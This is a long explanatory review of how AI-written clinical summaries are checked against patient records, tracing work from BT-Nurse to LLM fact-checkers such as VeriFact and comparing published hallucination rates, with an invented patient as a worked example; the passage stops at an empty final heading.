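# Evaluating AI-written clinical summaries against the patient record: what earlier medical text generation teaches

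## Patient records, written summaries and the ways of testing them

A clinical summary is a short account of a patient's condition and treatment, for a reader who has no time to read the whole record. Hospital doctors write one when a patient goes home, so that the family doctor can take over care, and nurses pass one on at the end of a shift. Since the 1990s, researchers have built computer programs that write such texts. The early programs followed hand-written rules, while recent ones use a large language model (LLM), a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text and writes by predicting the next piece of text.

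LLM summaries have moved from research into daily use. At Duke University's hospitals, a tool called Scout searches a patient's record and writes answers to questions about it. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, counted 80,465 tasks from 2,635 users in 11 months.

LLM text is fluent, meaning it reads smoothly whether or not it is true. In *Natural Language Generation*, an overview of the field, van Miltenburg and Lin (2025) contrast rule-based programs, which tend to produce correct but sometimes clumsy text, with neural networks, which tend to produce smooth text that is sometimes wrong. A wrong sentence in smooth prose looks just like a right one, so readers can tell them apart only by checking the record.

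### What a patient's record holds

The structured part of an electronic patient record consists of codes and numbers for laboratory values, vital signs such as pulse and temperature, drug orders, and timestamped events. Ganzinger, Kunz and colleagues (2025), in *Automated generation of discharge summaries*, count data as structured only if they refer to a well-defined coding scheme, so free text under fixed headings does not qualify. The rest of the record is mainly clinical notes, the free text in which staff record symptoms, findings, reasoning and plans. Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, put free text at about 80% of the record.

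An invented patient shows what the structured part looks like. No hospital treated this person, and the figures serve only as an illustration.

| Invented record | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Normal range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium (mmol/L) | 5.6 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 3.5 to 5.0 |
| Creatinine (µmol/L) | 210 | 180 | 155 | 148 | 60 to 110 |
| Spironolactone | stopped | | | | |
| Furosemide | | 40 mg daily, started | 40 mg | 40 mg, continues at discharge | |

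Potassium is a salt in the blood, and the heart can lose its rhythm when the level is too high or too low. Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys clear, so a high value is a sign of poor kidney function. Spironolactone and furosemide both make the body pass more water, but spironolactone tends to raise potassium and furosemide tends to lower it.

The table contains no diagnosis and no reasons for the doctors' decisions. It shows that they stopped spironolactone on a day when potassium was high, but not whether they stopped it for that reason. A clinical note from day 1 might include both the diagnosis and the reason in a single line. Doctors also interpret the numbers in their notes, writing "kidney function improving" where the structured record has only 210, 180 and 155.

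### The older route from data to text

Natural language generation (NLG) is the production of text by computer, and researchers call it data-to-text when the input is data rather than text. BabyTalk, a project of the universities of Aberdeen and Edinburgh in the late 2000s, produced several data-to-text systems for neonatal intensive care, where monitors record newborn babies' heartbeat and oxygen level every second. *Automatic generation of textual summaries from neonatal intensive care data* (Portet, Reiter and colleagues, 2009) presents BT-45, which summarised about 45 minutes of signals and events for staff deciding what to do next. BT-Nurse summarised a twelve-hour shift for the nurses, and BT-Family wrote for the babies' parents. An earlier Aberdeen system, STOP, turned smokers' answers to a questionnaire into personal letters that encouraged them to quit. Other groups worked on adult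 patients. *Data-to-text summarisation of patient records* (2013), for example, presents a program that condensed cancer patients' histories for their doctors.

In *BT-Nurse*, Hunter, Freer and colleagues describe that system as a pipeline of modules, each working on the output of the one before. The pipeline starts with the ward's own record system. One module translates the record's entries into a common vocabulary of events, so that the typed phrase "bolus of sodium chloride infusing" becomes a drug event with a named drug and a method. Another fills gaps, such as estimating from the hourly ventilation readings when a baby received a breathing tube if nobody entered the time.

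The next step, signal analysis, removes false readings from the second-by-second data and picks out longer trends and events, such as a spell of slow heartbeat or a drop in oxygen. The invented patient has only four potassium values, a day apart, so this step would find only a fall over four days and a last value below the normal range.

The interpretation step then applies medical knowledge, using rules the team drew up in long sessions with a consultant neonatologist and a senior neonatal nurse. Some rules estimate how much an event matters, others combine several readings into a named condition, and others link events as cause and effect. For the invented patient, a rule could give a potassium of 3.2 high importance and link the fall to furosemide. The text could include that link only if an expert had supplied such a rule.

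Document planning determines the content. In BT-Nurse, the section on the baby's current status had fixed slots, while the section on events during the shift took the few most important events and built a paragraph around each. The program then picks a phrase for each event, merges phrases into sentences, and passes the result to a grammar engine called SimpleNLG, which handles details such as word order and verb endings. For the invented patient, a pipeline of this type might write, "Potassium fell from 5.6 to 3.2 mmol/L over four days and is now below the normal range."

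An engineer can inspect any step in such a chain and see which reading or rule led to a phrase. But the approach is laborious and narrow in scope. BT-Nurse covered breathing and circulation, two of the ten body systems the ward used to organise its information. Nurses rated most of its summaries accurate but often asked for more content.

### A language model prompted with the record

An LLM receives the record and an instruction as input text, called a prompt, and outputs the summary in one piece. The network works out trends, importance, causes and wording internally, without producing a list of selected events to inspect.

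Ganzinger and colleagues had a language model write doctor's letters from the structured data of 25 patients who had had pancreatic surgery in Heidelberg. Their prompt told the model to act as a ward doctor writing to the patient's general practitioner, and described the two sections the letter should have. Both instructions improved the output on a test case. Telling the model to select only the relevant information did not, and neither did telling it to write "MISSING" where information was lacking. The team kept part of the older pipeline by using rules to prepare the data. These rules let laboratory values through only if they were abnormal, and recorded a surgical drain as "timely removal" if it came out within three days, so much of the content had been selected before the data reached the model.

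Scout runs a series of searches through notes, laboratory results, medications and reports, and links each claim to the note or value behind it. Its users write their own instructions, and Yeh and colleagues found 46,485 different prompts among the 80,465 tasks. A trial of Scout can therefore only sample the requests that users will make, whereas the ward trial of BT-Nurse covered the only type of document it produced.

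For the invented patient, imagine that an LLM returns the following summary, which is invented too:

> "Potassium was high on admission because of spironolactone and settled with treatment, and kidney function returned to normal."

The summary sounds like something a doctor would write and is easier to take in than the table, but only part of it agrees with the table.

The two designs can be combined, with rules for the analysis and an LLM for the wording. Cheng, Han and Sun (2026) tested this on sleep-tracker data in *Think Fast, Talk Smart*. Ordinary code compared a night with the user's average, chose which measure to report, and allowed the text to name a cause, such as alcohol or stress, only if the user had logged it. An LLM then put these facts into sentences. The researchers compared this with a single LLM call that did everything, with the same rules in its prompt. Over 280 nights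 and six models, an average of 0.7% of the combined design's numerical claims were unsupported or wrong. The single call's rate ranged from 11% to 54% across models, and from 3% to 39% after the researchers added worked examples and more explicit instructions. When they moved only the choice of cause from code to an LLM, about a quarter of the texts named a cause that the log did not support.

The authors work for Eight Sleep, a sleep-technology company, and most of the models they tested were small and cheap, so the exact rates may not hold for stronger ones. The record of a night's sleep is also much simpler than that of a hospital stay. Still, the experiment separates tasks that a finished summary combines, and it shows that a model can fail at one of them and still write smooth prose.

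### Judging the text, or measuring its effect

An intrinsic evaluation judges the text itself. An extrinsic evaluation measures the text's effect on something else, such as a user's performance at a task, the example given in the reporting form in *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a paper on legal language. In an intrinsic test for the invented patient, a doctor might check the summary against the table or rate its clarity from one to five. In an extrinsic test, evaluators might give the summary to some doctors and the table to others, then count how many in each group order another potassium test.

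Researchers tested the older medical systems both intrinsically and extrinsically. Nurses who used BT-Nurse marked whether they found each summary understandable, accurate and helpful. All three judgements are intrinsic, including helpfulness, because the nurses gave their opinion of whether a summary helped, not a measurement of its effect. In extrinsic tests, clinicians made decisions about as well with BT-45's texts as with graphs, and a clinical trial found that STOP's letters led no more smokers to quit than a standard letter did.

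Checking a summary closely requires splitting it into atomic claims, the smallest statements that someone can check individually, such as "potassium was high on admission". A claim is unsupported if the record gives no evidence for it, though it may still be true. In many papers, "hallucination" roughly means content that a model adds without support in its input, but the exact definition varies. The review *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for unsupported claims, nonsense and contradictions of fact. An omission is information in the record that the reader needed but the summary leaves out.

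Checking by experts is slow and expensive, so researchers also use automatic scores. Most of these compare the generated text with a reference summary that a person wrote from the same record. The best known, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. In its simplest form, the score is the length of that series divided by the number of words in the reference. If the reference is "Potassium was low at discharge", the false sentence "Potassium was normal at discharge" shares four of its five words in order and scores 0.8. The true sentence "Low potassium on discharge" shares only two in order and scores 0.4. BERTScore, a later measure, represents each word as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, and matches words by the similarity of those lists. It handles rewording better, but it also depends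 on a good reference. BT-Nurse could not have been scored in this way, because nurses on that ward did not write detailed shift reports.

Researchers adopted these methods gradually. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, reviewed the 25 papers from the field's 1990 international conference and found none with a structured numerical test of a hypothesis. By 2000 researchers were trying ratings, automatic scores and task-based experiments. Reiter argues that LLMs have since made two standard measures less useful. Readability ratings are less informative when nearly every text is readable, and similarity to a human reference is a poor target when the generated text may be better. Many researchers now use an LLM grader, a language model that scores or checks another model's text. Reiter says this works well for some purposes and badly for others, and that many who rely on it have not checked whether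 it works for theirs.

### Notes as input, or data

BT-Nurse and BT-45 worked mainly from data, whereas many LLM studies start from free text. In *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues (2025) reviewed 30 studies from the years up to June 2024. Of the 15 studies with a stated input format, 13 used free text alone and two added structured data such as patients' demographic details. The reviewers excluded studies without free text, so their count cannot show how many teams worked from data alone.

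Tools in hospitals have taken the same approach. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, asked ten doctors to try a summariser inside Epic, a widely used record system. The summariser was given selected discharge summaries and notes from clinics and the emergency department. To generate discharge summaries at a London hospital group, Carenzo and colleagues joined the notes from a patient's stay in chronological order and gave them to GPT-4.

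The meaning of a good result depends on the input. Whoever wrote the notes has already done much of what BT-Nurse does in its middle steps, by spotting the trend, naming the condition and suggesting a cause. Good summaries of notes therefore show that a model can select and reword information, but not that it can detect an overnight drop in potassium from 4.4 to 3.2.

The standard of truth also changes. A doctor might write "potassium back to normal" in the invented patient's notes on day 3, when potassium is 4.4, and the notes might have no entry for day 4. A model that repeats the phrase is faithful to its input, and an evaluator who has only the notes will mark it as correct.

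Notes and structured data often don't match in real records. In *Towards Error-Free EHRs*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) had annotators compare 8,042 items in 105 clinical notes with the same patients' structured tables. The tables did not support 2,195 of the items (27%), including 1,456 of the 3,497 items in discharge summaries (42%). These percentages are not error rates for the notes, because the annotators used one label for contradictions and missing entries, and sometimes the table is incomplete. A summary can therefore pass a check against the notes and fail a check against the tables, or the reverse.

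A summary written from structured data alone can miss much of what a doctor's letter contains. When Ganzinger and colleagues compared ten doctors' letters with their structured data, only 54% of the text in the two main sections, by number of characters, had a counterpart in the data. Some of the rest was in free text or on scanned paper forms, and some may have come from the doctor's own synthesis. The data given to the model were also tidier than a hospital's usual tables, because a doctoral student had extracted the details of each stay by hand from mostly free-text records.

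## Accuracy: checking each statement against the record

A summary is accurate if what it states about the patient is true. The usual way to measure this is to split the summary into atomic claims and compare each one with the record. A claim is supported if the record shows that it is true, contradicted if the record shows that it is false, and otherwise unsupported. Claim precision is the share of supported claims:

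claim precision = supported claims ÷ all claims

The LLM summary of the invented patient contains four claims.

| Claim | Evidence in the table | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Potassium was high on admission | 5.6 on day 1, above the limit of 5.0 | Supported |
| Spironolactone caused the high potassium | Spironolactone stopped on day 1, no reason given | Unsupported |
| Potassium settled with treatment | 4.4 on day 3, but 3.2 on day 4, below the normal range | Contradicted |
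| Kidney function returned to normal | Creatinine 148 on day 4, above the limit of 110 | Contradicted |

One claim in four is supported, so claim precision is 0.25.

This figure gives all errors equal weight, although some matter more than others. The claim about spironolactone may well be true, but the claim that potassium settled is dangerous because the patient is going home with low potassium and a drug that tends to lower it further. Claim precision also does not measure omissions, so a summary containing only the first claim would score a perfect 1.0.

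The score also depends on how the checker splits and reads the text. "Settled with treatment" could count as two claims, that potassium settled and that treatment was the reason, which would make the score 0.2 (one in five). A lenient checker might instead take "settled" to mean only that the high level came down, so the claim would pass and the score would double from 0.25 to 0.5.

### Nurses' ratings on the ward

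Hunter and colleagues evaluated BT-Nurse by asking nurses whether each summary was accurate as a whole, rather than by counting claims. The program ran for two months in the neonatal intensive care unit of the Royal Infirmary of Edinburgh. Towards the end of selected shifts, it generated a summary from the live record in under a minute and displayed it beside the baby's cot. A nurse read the summary and chose agree, disagree or neutral for whether it was understandable, accurate and helpful. For helpfulness, nurses finishing a shift judged whether it would help them write their own summary, and nurses starting one judged whether it would help them plan care.

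The study comprised 165 trials, each of them one nurse's verdict on one summary. It involved 54 nurses and 31 babies.

| Share of trials | Outgoing nurses (73 trials) | Incoming nurses (92 trials) | All (165 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that the text was understandable | 87.7% | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| Agreed that it was accurate | 65.8% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| Neutral on accuracy | 24.7% | 23.9% | 24.2% |
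| Disagreed that it was accurate | 9.6% | 2.2% | 5.5% |
| Agreed that it was helpful | 61.6% | 56.5% | 58.8% |

The score for accuracy was 20 points below the score for understandability, so the nurses evidently did not assume that a readable text was correct. Few of them called a summary inaccurate, but nearly a quarter of the answers on accuracy were neutral. A neutral answer could mean that the nurse had noticed a small mistake or could not tell whether the summary was accurate.

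Outgoing nurses disputed the accuracy of the text in seven of their 73 trials, and incoming nurses in two of their 92. The outgoing nurses may have been better able to spot mistakes because they had just spent the shift looking after the baby, while the incoming nurses relied on a spoken handover and the charts. But the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups' answers on accuracy overall, and nine disputed trials are too few to settle the question.

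Nurses could also add comments, and 46 of these concerned wrong content. Most of the mistakes came from software bugs. For example, the program sometimes listed resolved problems as current because it misread a database table. Others came from errors in the patient record, which BT-Nurse had reproduced faithfully. Nurses noticed these errors because they knew the baby, and checking each claim against the record would not have caught them.

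These results cannot give claim precision, because nobody counted the claims in the summaries or checked them one by one. A nurse who overlooked a mistake would have rated the text as accurate. Hunter and colleagues concluded that hospitals could not use the program until it was about as accurate as the record system.

### Marking individual mistakes

Ehud Reiter, one of the BT-Nurse researchers, later helped to design a stricter test, described in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (Thomson and Reiter, 2020). Instead of giving a text an overall rating, three annotators separately underline every factual mistake, assign it to a category and supply a correction. The researchers then merge the three versions and keep the majority view. If a sentence allows more than one correction, the annotators choose the one with the fewest changes. If a sentence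 credits one player with another's points and rebounds, for example, they mark one wrong name rather than two wrong numbers.

Thomson and Reiter tried the protocol on 21 basketball reports, seven from each of three neural data-to-text systems that other researchers published between 2017 and 2020. The reports averaged 289 words, and the annotators found 418 mistakes in them, or about 20 per report. The table gives the number of mistakes in each category and illustrates the categories with examples about the invented patient.

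| Category | Mistakes in the basketball reports | Example for the invented patient |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect number | 184 | "Potassium was 2.3 at discharge" |
| Incorrect name | 105 | "Doctors stopped furosemide on day 1" |
| Incorrect word | 80 | "Kidney function returned to normal" |
| Context error | 19 | "Doctors started furosemide. Potassium was 5.6." |
| Not checkable | 6 | "Spironolactone caused the high potassium" |
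| Other | 3 | |

The annotators reached no majority on the remaining 21 mistakes. A context error is a phrase that leads the reader to a false conclusion. In the example, both sentences are true, but their order wrongly suggests that potassium was high after the patient started furosemide rather than before.

In their protocol, Thomson and Reiter judged texts by what was true in the world, not by what was in the data. For example, some of the basketball systems named a team's next opponent although their data contained nothing about future games. Thomson and Reiter did not count this as a mistake if the guess happened to be right. They argued that this approach is closer to what users want and easier for annotators who know the subject, but acknowledged that other researchers disagree.

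The choice of rule matters more in medicine than in basketball, because anyone can look up who played whom, but the patient's record is often the only evidence of what happened on a ward. Under Thomson and Reiter's rule, the errors that BT-Nurse copied from the record count as mistakes, and an unsupported claim about spironolactone does not if the doctor confirms it. Under the stricter rule, which most LLM studies use, the copied errors don't count as mistakes, but the spironolactone claim does.

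The method is expensive. Checking one 300-word report cost about $30 in worker payments and fees, and took half an hour of a researcher's time. To qualify, online workers had to find at least 70% of the known mistakes in a sample text, and only four of the 18 who tried passed. Thomson and Reiter doubted that online workers could check medical texts at all. They therefore offered the protocol as a standard against which other researchers could test cheaper methods. In a competition that followed, teams tried to find the mistakes in data-to-text output by other means. *Generation Challenges* (2021), the organisers' report, describes the entries as a major advance.

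### Splitting and judging by machine

Current automatic methods follow the procedure from the start of this section. One program splits the summary into claims, and another tests each claim against the record, usually for entailment. A text entails a claim if anyone who accepts the text must also accept the claim. For example, a scan report of increased fluid around the left lung entails that there is fluid around that lung. Some researchers use a small neural network trained for this task, which labels each pair of texts as entailment (supported), contradiction (contradicted) or neutral (unsupported). Others give the claim and the evidence to an LLM and ask for a verdict with reasons.

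In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) used an LLM to check claims against the record. They took the records of 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital, and had Llama 3.1 70B write an account of each patient's hospital stay. The same model then split the accounts into claims. For each claim, the system searched the patient's notes for up to 50 of the most relevant facts and passed them to Llama 3.1 70B, which labelled the claim "Supported", "Not Supported" (contradicted or only partly supported) or "Not Addressed" (absent from the notes).

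In an account of a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct, VeriFact labelled 27 of 30 claims as supported. One of the other three was that doctors had put him on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. He did have septic shock and a breathing tube, so a reader without the nursing notes would have had no reason to doubt the claim, but according to them the tube was for a procedure.

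To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements, some from the LLM's accounts and some from accounts by the patients' own doctors. Three clinicians labelled each statement. On atomic claims from the LLM's accounts, pairs of clinicians agreed 88.5% of the time, and VeriFact at its best agreed with the clinicians' majority verdict 88.8% of the time. The VeriFact paper concludes that the system performs as well as an individual clinician. But the comparison favours VeriFact, because a majority vote evens out individual errors, and a single clinician would probably also agree with the majority more often than with another clinician.

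Clinicians also agreed far less often on the claims that matter most. Among the LLM's claims that at least one clinician had labelled "Not Supported", pairs of clinicians agreed only 34.0% of the time. With three raters, a two-to-one split counts as 33% agreement, so all three rarely rejected the same claim. Overall agreement was high because most of the LLM's claims were correct and clinicians easily agreed about those, but their labels are an unstable standard for the minority of claims that may be wrong.

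VeriFact can go wrong at other steps too. If the search misses a relevant note, a true claim looks unsupported. The system did better when it retrieved more facts. Splitting sentences into claims can also create nonsense. The LLM split one sentence that listed several tests and findings, and produced the claim that an ultrasound of the heart had shown no infection around the eyes. The system also treats everything in the notes as true, including mistakes that staff have copied from one note to the next. It checks only notes, so it could not compare the invented summary with a table of potassium values. A checker would have to look up the right rows and interpret them. Kwon and colleagues built an LLM tool that queries a patient's tables in this way.

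Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024), in *FactEHR*, examined the splitting step more closely. They had four LLMs split 2,168 clinical notes from three hospital systems into claims. To score the result, they used a formula that is claim precision in symbols:

P = (1/|C|) × Σ [d ⊨ c]

Here C is the set of claims, |C| is the number of claims, and d is the source document. The bracket equals 1 if d entails claim c and 0 otherwise.

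The models differed widely in how finely they split the same text. On discharge summaries, o1-mini produced 1.55 claims per sentence and Llama 3 8B only 0.60. Two teams using different splitters can therefore report different precision for the same summary. Medical experts who reviewed a sample of 20 notes judged all of GPT-4o's claims correct, compared with 96% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's and 45% of Llama 3 8B's. Only one in 20 of the claim lists they examined captured everything in its note. These omissions also affect accuracy scores, because the judge never checks a sentence that the splitter skips.

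*FactEHR* used GPT-4o as its judge and tested it against expert labels on 1,036 pairs. The experts accepted 86% of the pairs that GPT-4o accepted, and GPT-4o accepted 96% of the pairs that the experts accepted. GPT-4o therefore accepted about 12% more pairs than the experts did (0.96 ÷ 0.86 = 1.12). A judge that accepts more pairs than experts do makes a text look more accurate than experts would find it.

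Statements can also be checked without an LLM. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025) compared claims with the record using fixed tests for negation, timing and numbers, and a measure of similarity in meaning. Their checker reached a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.82 on 3,786 claims from 104 summaries, which were written by a version of LLaMA-3.1-8B that they had trained on discharge summaries. Those scores are no better than an LLM judge's, but an engineer can trace each verdict to the test behind it, much as with the rules in BT-Nurse.

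### Summaries written from structured records

Most of this work concerns summaries of notes. In *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives*, Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber (October 2026) studied the older task of turning data into text. They used 500 one-day records of menstrual health, with fields such as cycle phase, sleep, resting heart rate and symptoms. A program generated the records from known relationships between these variables and hid some fields, as if the user had not tracked them. Three LLMs (GPT-4o, the mid-sized Qwen2.5-14B and the small Phi-4-mini) each wrote a summary of every record for the user.

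The team tested each model under three conditions. In the plain condition, they prompted it for a summary with little further guidance. The constrained condition added instructions to stick to the facts in the record, preserve uncertainty and not diagnose. The retrieval condition kept these instructions and added plain-language definitions of medical terms, found by searching a collection of definitions. With 500 records, three models and three conditions, the team had 4,500 summaries to check.

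They measured faithfulness by the share of claims without support:

M = (1/|A|) × Σ (1 − s(a))

A is the set of claims in a summary, and s(a) equals 1 if the record entails claim a and 0 otherwise. Contradicted and unsupported claims therefore both count against the summary. M is thus 1 minus claim precision and would be 0.75 for the invented summary. A small entailment network trained on medical text classified each claim as entailed or not.

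| Share of claims without support | Plain prompt | Constrained | Constrained with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.264 | 0.186 | 0.152 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.190 | 0.165 | 0.162 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| All three models | 0.242 | 0.188 | 0.178 |

The instructions reduced the rate for every model, though they also made the summaries harder to read. The apparent benefit of retrieval is less certain, because Ayadi and colleagues changed the scoring for that condition. At first the judge checked claims only against the record, so when a model explained heart rate variability with a definition it had retrieved, the explanation counted as unsupported. The team then recounted, accepting any claim that either the record or the retrieved text entailed. After the recount, retrieval gave a clear improvement for GPT-4o and no significant change for the other two models. In the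 other conditions, correct explanations drawn from a model's own general knowledge still counted as unsupported.

The researchers also checked for unsupported diagnoses by searching each summary for names of diseases that were not in the record. This search flagged more summaries as they added instructions and retrieval. When they read the flagged summaries, they found that nearly all the flags came from "pregnancy" and "ectopic pregnancy", terms the models had used to explain ovulation and fertile days. After they excluded these two terms, the search flagged no summaries from GPT-4o or Qwen2.5-14B and at most 0.6% of those from Phi-4-mini. Without reading the summaries, they would have reported that adding instructions and retrieval made the models diagnose more.

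Nobody compared the entailment network's classifications with human judgement, which the paper calls the most important task for further work. The plain prompt's figure of 0.242 therefore combines invented facts about the user, harmless explanations and network mistakes in unknown proportions, and is not an error rate. The comparison between the plain and constrained prompts is more reliable, because both were scored the same way. All three models date from 2024 or early 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

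Another way to check text against coded data is to convert the text back into data. In *LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data*, Maliha and Kabir (2026) worked with GPT and Gemini models and the records of 1,190 heart patients, which had 11 coded fields each. An LLM wrote a report from each record, corrected the report, extracted the values from it and converted them back into codes. On average, 94.61% of the fields matched the original record, and 45.3% of the reports matched in every field.

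This method needs no expert and no splitter, but it tests only whether the values can be recovered from the text. One of the paper's sample reports describes a woman's chest pain as "type 4, indicative of typical angina". In the usual coding of these data, type 4 means the patient has no chest pain. Extraction would recover the 4, and the field would count as correct, although the sentence misinforms the reader. The same report adds that the patient's blood pressure may contribute to her risk, despite an instruction to add no medical assumptions. Such additions have no field to match, so they don't affect the score.

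### Correct numbers and wrong descriptions

Glucose monitoring shows more clearly where models go wrong with purely numerical data. People with diabetes can wear a sensor that records their glucose every few minutes. Healey, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A case study on using a large language model*, gave GPT-4 two weeks of simulated readings for each of ten cases, together with a tool that let it write and run code. They first asked for ten standard figures, such as the average glucose level and the share of time below 70 mg/dL. GPT-4 got nine of the ten right in every case. It got the tenth, the share of time above 180 mg/dL, wrong in four cases because it left out the time above 250. The prompt contributed to the error by calling the range "level 1", which in recent guidelines covers only 181 to 250.

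GPT-4 then wrote five short texts describing the data in each case, on subjects such as high glucose, low glucose and the main clinical concern. Two diabetes doctors compared the texts with a standard report of the same readings and counted a text as accurate only if every part of it was true. Average scores for each subject ranged from 8 to 10 out of 10. One error came from faulty code that classified normal glucose as a long spell of high glucose. In three others, GPT-4 had calculated something different from what the question required. Three more were wrong clinical conclusions, often because of an adjective. One text called high glucose a "notable concern" in a patient whose level had gone above 180 only briefly, on three days.

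An evaluator can check a percentage against the data, but can't tell from the readings alone whether a concern is "notable". BT-Nurse used an expert's rule to make such judgements. An LLM uses words like "notable" without a stated threshold, so the evaluator has to supply one or ask a clinician.

Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes*, tested a newer model, GPT-5.1, and used ordinary code for the arithmetic, as Cheng and colleagues did with sleep data. The code calculated the standard figures, which GPT-5.1 used with graphs and medical guidelines to answer patients' questions about their glucose. Diabetes specialists rated the answers without knowing their source, and raised a major safety concern in three of 432 ratings. The result is encouraging, but the study tested answers to questions, not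 summaries. The raters also scored each answer for clinical accuracy without checking it claim by claim, and they did not see the calculated figures.

Similar uncertainty surrounds an evaluation from Careology, a company that makes an app for cancer patients. The app uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 to summarise the medicines, symptoms, vital signs, moods and diary entries that patients have logged. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026), Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues, all from the company, had a Mistral model grade 103 summaries. The summaries averaged 0.992 for factual accuracy and 0.944 for faithfulness to the data. Staff at a London hospital rated most of the summaries 4 or 5 out of 5, but gave some low marks for medication errors. The company investigated and found that the information the raters expected had never reached Claude. The staff were comparing the summaries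 with what they thought should be in them, while the Mistral model was comparing them with the input, so both judgements can be correct, as with the errors that BT-Nurse copied from the ward's record.

### Rates per sentence and per summary

Published hallucination rates for clinical text range from about 1% to over 40%, as much because studies count hallucinations differently as because the models differ. One of the lowest rates comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), which used an annotation platform called CREOLA. In this study, GPT-4-32k-0613, a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, wrote clinical notes from transcripts of primary care consultations. Its 18 experiments, with 25 transcripts each, produced 450 notes containing 12,999 sentences. Two doctors compared each sentence with the transcript, and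 a senior clinician settled their disagreements. A sentence counted as hallucinated if the transcript contained no evidence for it.

The doctors found 191 hallucinated sentences, or 1.47%. They classed 84 of these (44%) as major, meaning the mistake could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it. Fabrications made up 82 of the 191, and 56 were negations, which contradicted something from the consultation. Another 33 were errors of context, and 20 were errors about causes. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan for further care, which sets out what colleagues and patients should do.

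The rate may not carry over to summaries of hospital records, because the source here was a transcript of one conversation, which is shorter and more orderly than a record. It is also an average over good and bad prompts. In one experiment, GPT-4 extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. This produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, compared with nine when a structured prompt had the model write the note directly. Splitting text into facts made this model less accurate when used as a writing step, though it is useful for checking.

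*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) cites another study in which 42% of GPT-4 summaries contained hallucinations. That figure counts whole summaries, whereas the 1.47% counts sentences. The notes in the study by Asgari and colleagues had about 29 sentences each, so if the hallucinations had been spread at random, about 35% of the notes would have contained at least one. The real share was probably lower, since the errors clustered in certain experiments, but the calculation shows that most of the gap can come from counting summaries instead of sentences.

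Even per sentence, the results vary widely. *CuraView* (2026) reports that 45 of 154 sentences (29%) in discharge summaries by Meditron-7B, a small open medical model, were hallucinated. The judge was another LLM, a specially trained version of Qwen3-14B, and no doctor confirmed its verdicts, so the paper presents the figure as a screening estimate. The study by Asgari and colleagues used a different writing model, different source documents and a different judge, so it is unclear how much each contributes to the twentyfold difference.

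The wording of a request can also affect accuracy. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B fixed questions about the records of 183 patients who had had breast cancer screening or treatment. The model answered 95.3% of them correctly, and a clinical review found significant errors in 2.9% of its answers. When the researchers rephrased the questions without changing their meaning, 0.96% of all responses changed from correct to seriously wrong or the reverse. Accuracy measured with one fixed prompt is therefore only a rough guide to the accuracy of a tool like Scout.

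Finally, hallucination rates depend on the definition used. *AgenticSum* (2026) uses a strict one that counts anything without direct support in the source. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) allows general medical knowledge and advice, because summaries for patients often include them. Under that rule, some of the unsupported claims in the menstrual health summaries would not have counted as hallucinations. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) goes further and argues that strict rules misclassify clinical reasoning as fabrication.

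The invented patient shows why this is hard to resolve. Any doctor would infer from the falling creatinine that kidney function is improving, so a rule that rejects this claim is too strict. A doctor might also infer that spironolactone caused the high potassium, but poor kidney function can raise potassium too, and the table cannot show which caused the rise. A rule that allows clinical inference therefore has to specify how much evidence an inference needs, and two evaluators who set that level differently will report different precision for the same summary.

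## What connecting words add: cause, time and certainty

Prose has to connect values that a table only lists. In the invented patient's table, a potassium of 5.6 and a stopped drug appear in the same column with no stated relation. Joining them in one sentence takes a connecting word, which usually adds a claim of its own. "Because" indicates a cause, "then" indicates an order in time, and "settled" indicates that a change is over.

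The sentences below use the same entries from the table, and only the connection differs.

| Sentence | What the connection claims |
|---|---|
| "Doctors stopped spironolactone on day 1. Potassium was 5.6 on day 1 and 5.1 on day 2." | Nothing, although a reader may suspect a link |
| "Potassium fell after doctors stopped spironolactone." | An order in time, which the table supports |
| "Potassium fell, probably because doctors stopped spironolactone." | A likely cause |
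| "Potassium fell because doctors stopped spironolactone." | A definite cause |

The table isn't enough to confirm either sentence with "because". Stopping spironolactone would lower potassium, but so would better kidney function or the furosemide the patient started on day 2.

Some of these extra claims are easy to miss. The invented LLM summary ends with "kidney function returned to normal". The last creatinine value contradicts "normal", but "returned" also implies that the patient's kidneys worked normally before this illness. The table has no creatinine value from before day 1, when it was 210, so the patient may have had poor kidney function for years.

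Splitting a summary into atomic claims can remove the connection between them. A splitter might turn "Potassium fell because doctors stopped spironolactone" into "potassium fell" and "doctors stopped spironolactone". Both claims would pass, and the judge would never check whether stopping spironolactone caused the fall.

### A decrease to a higher number

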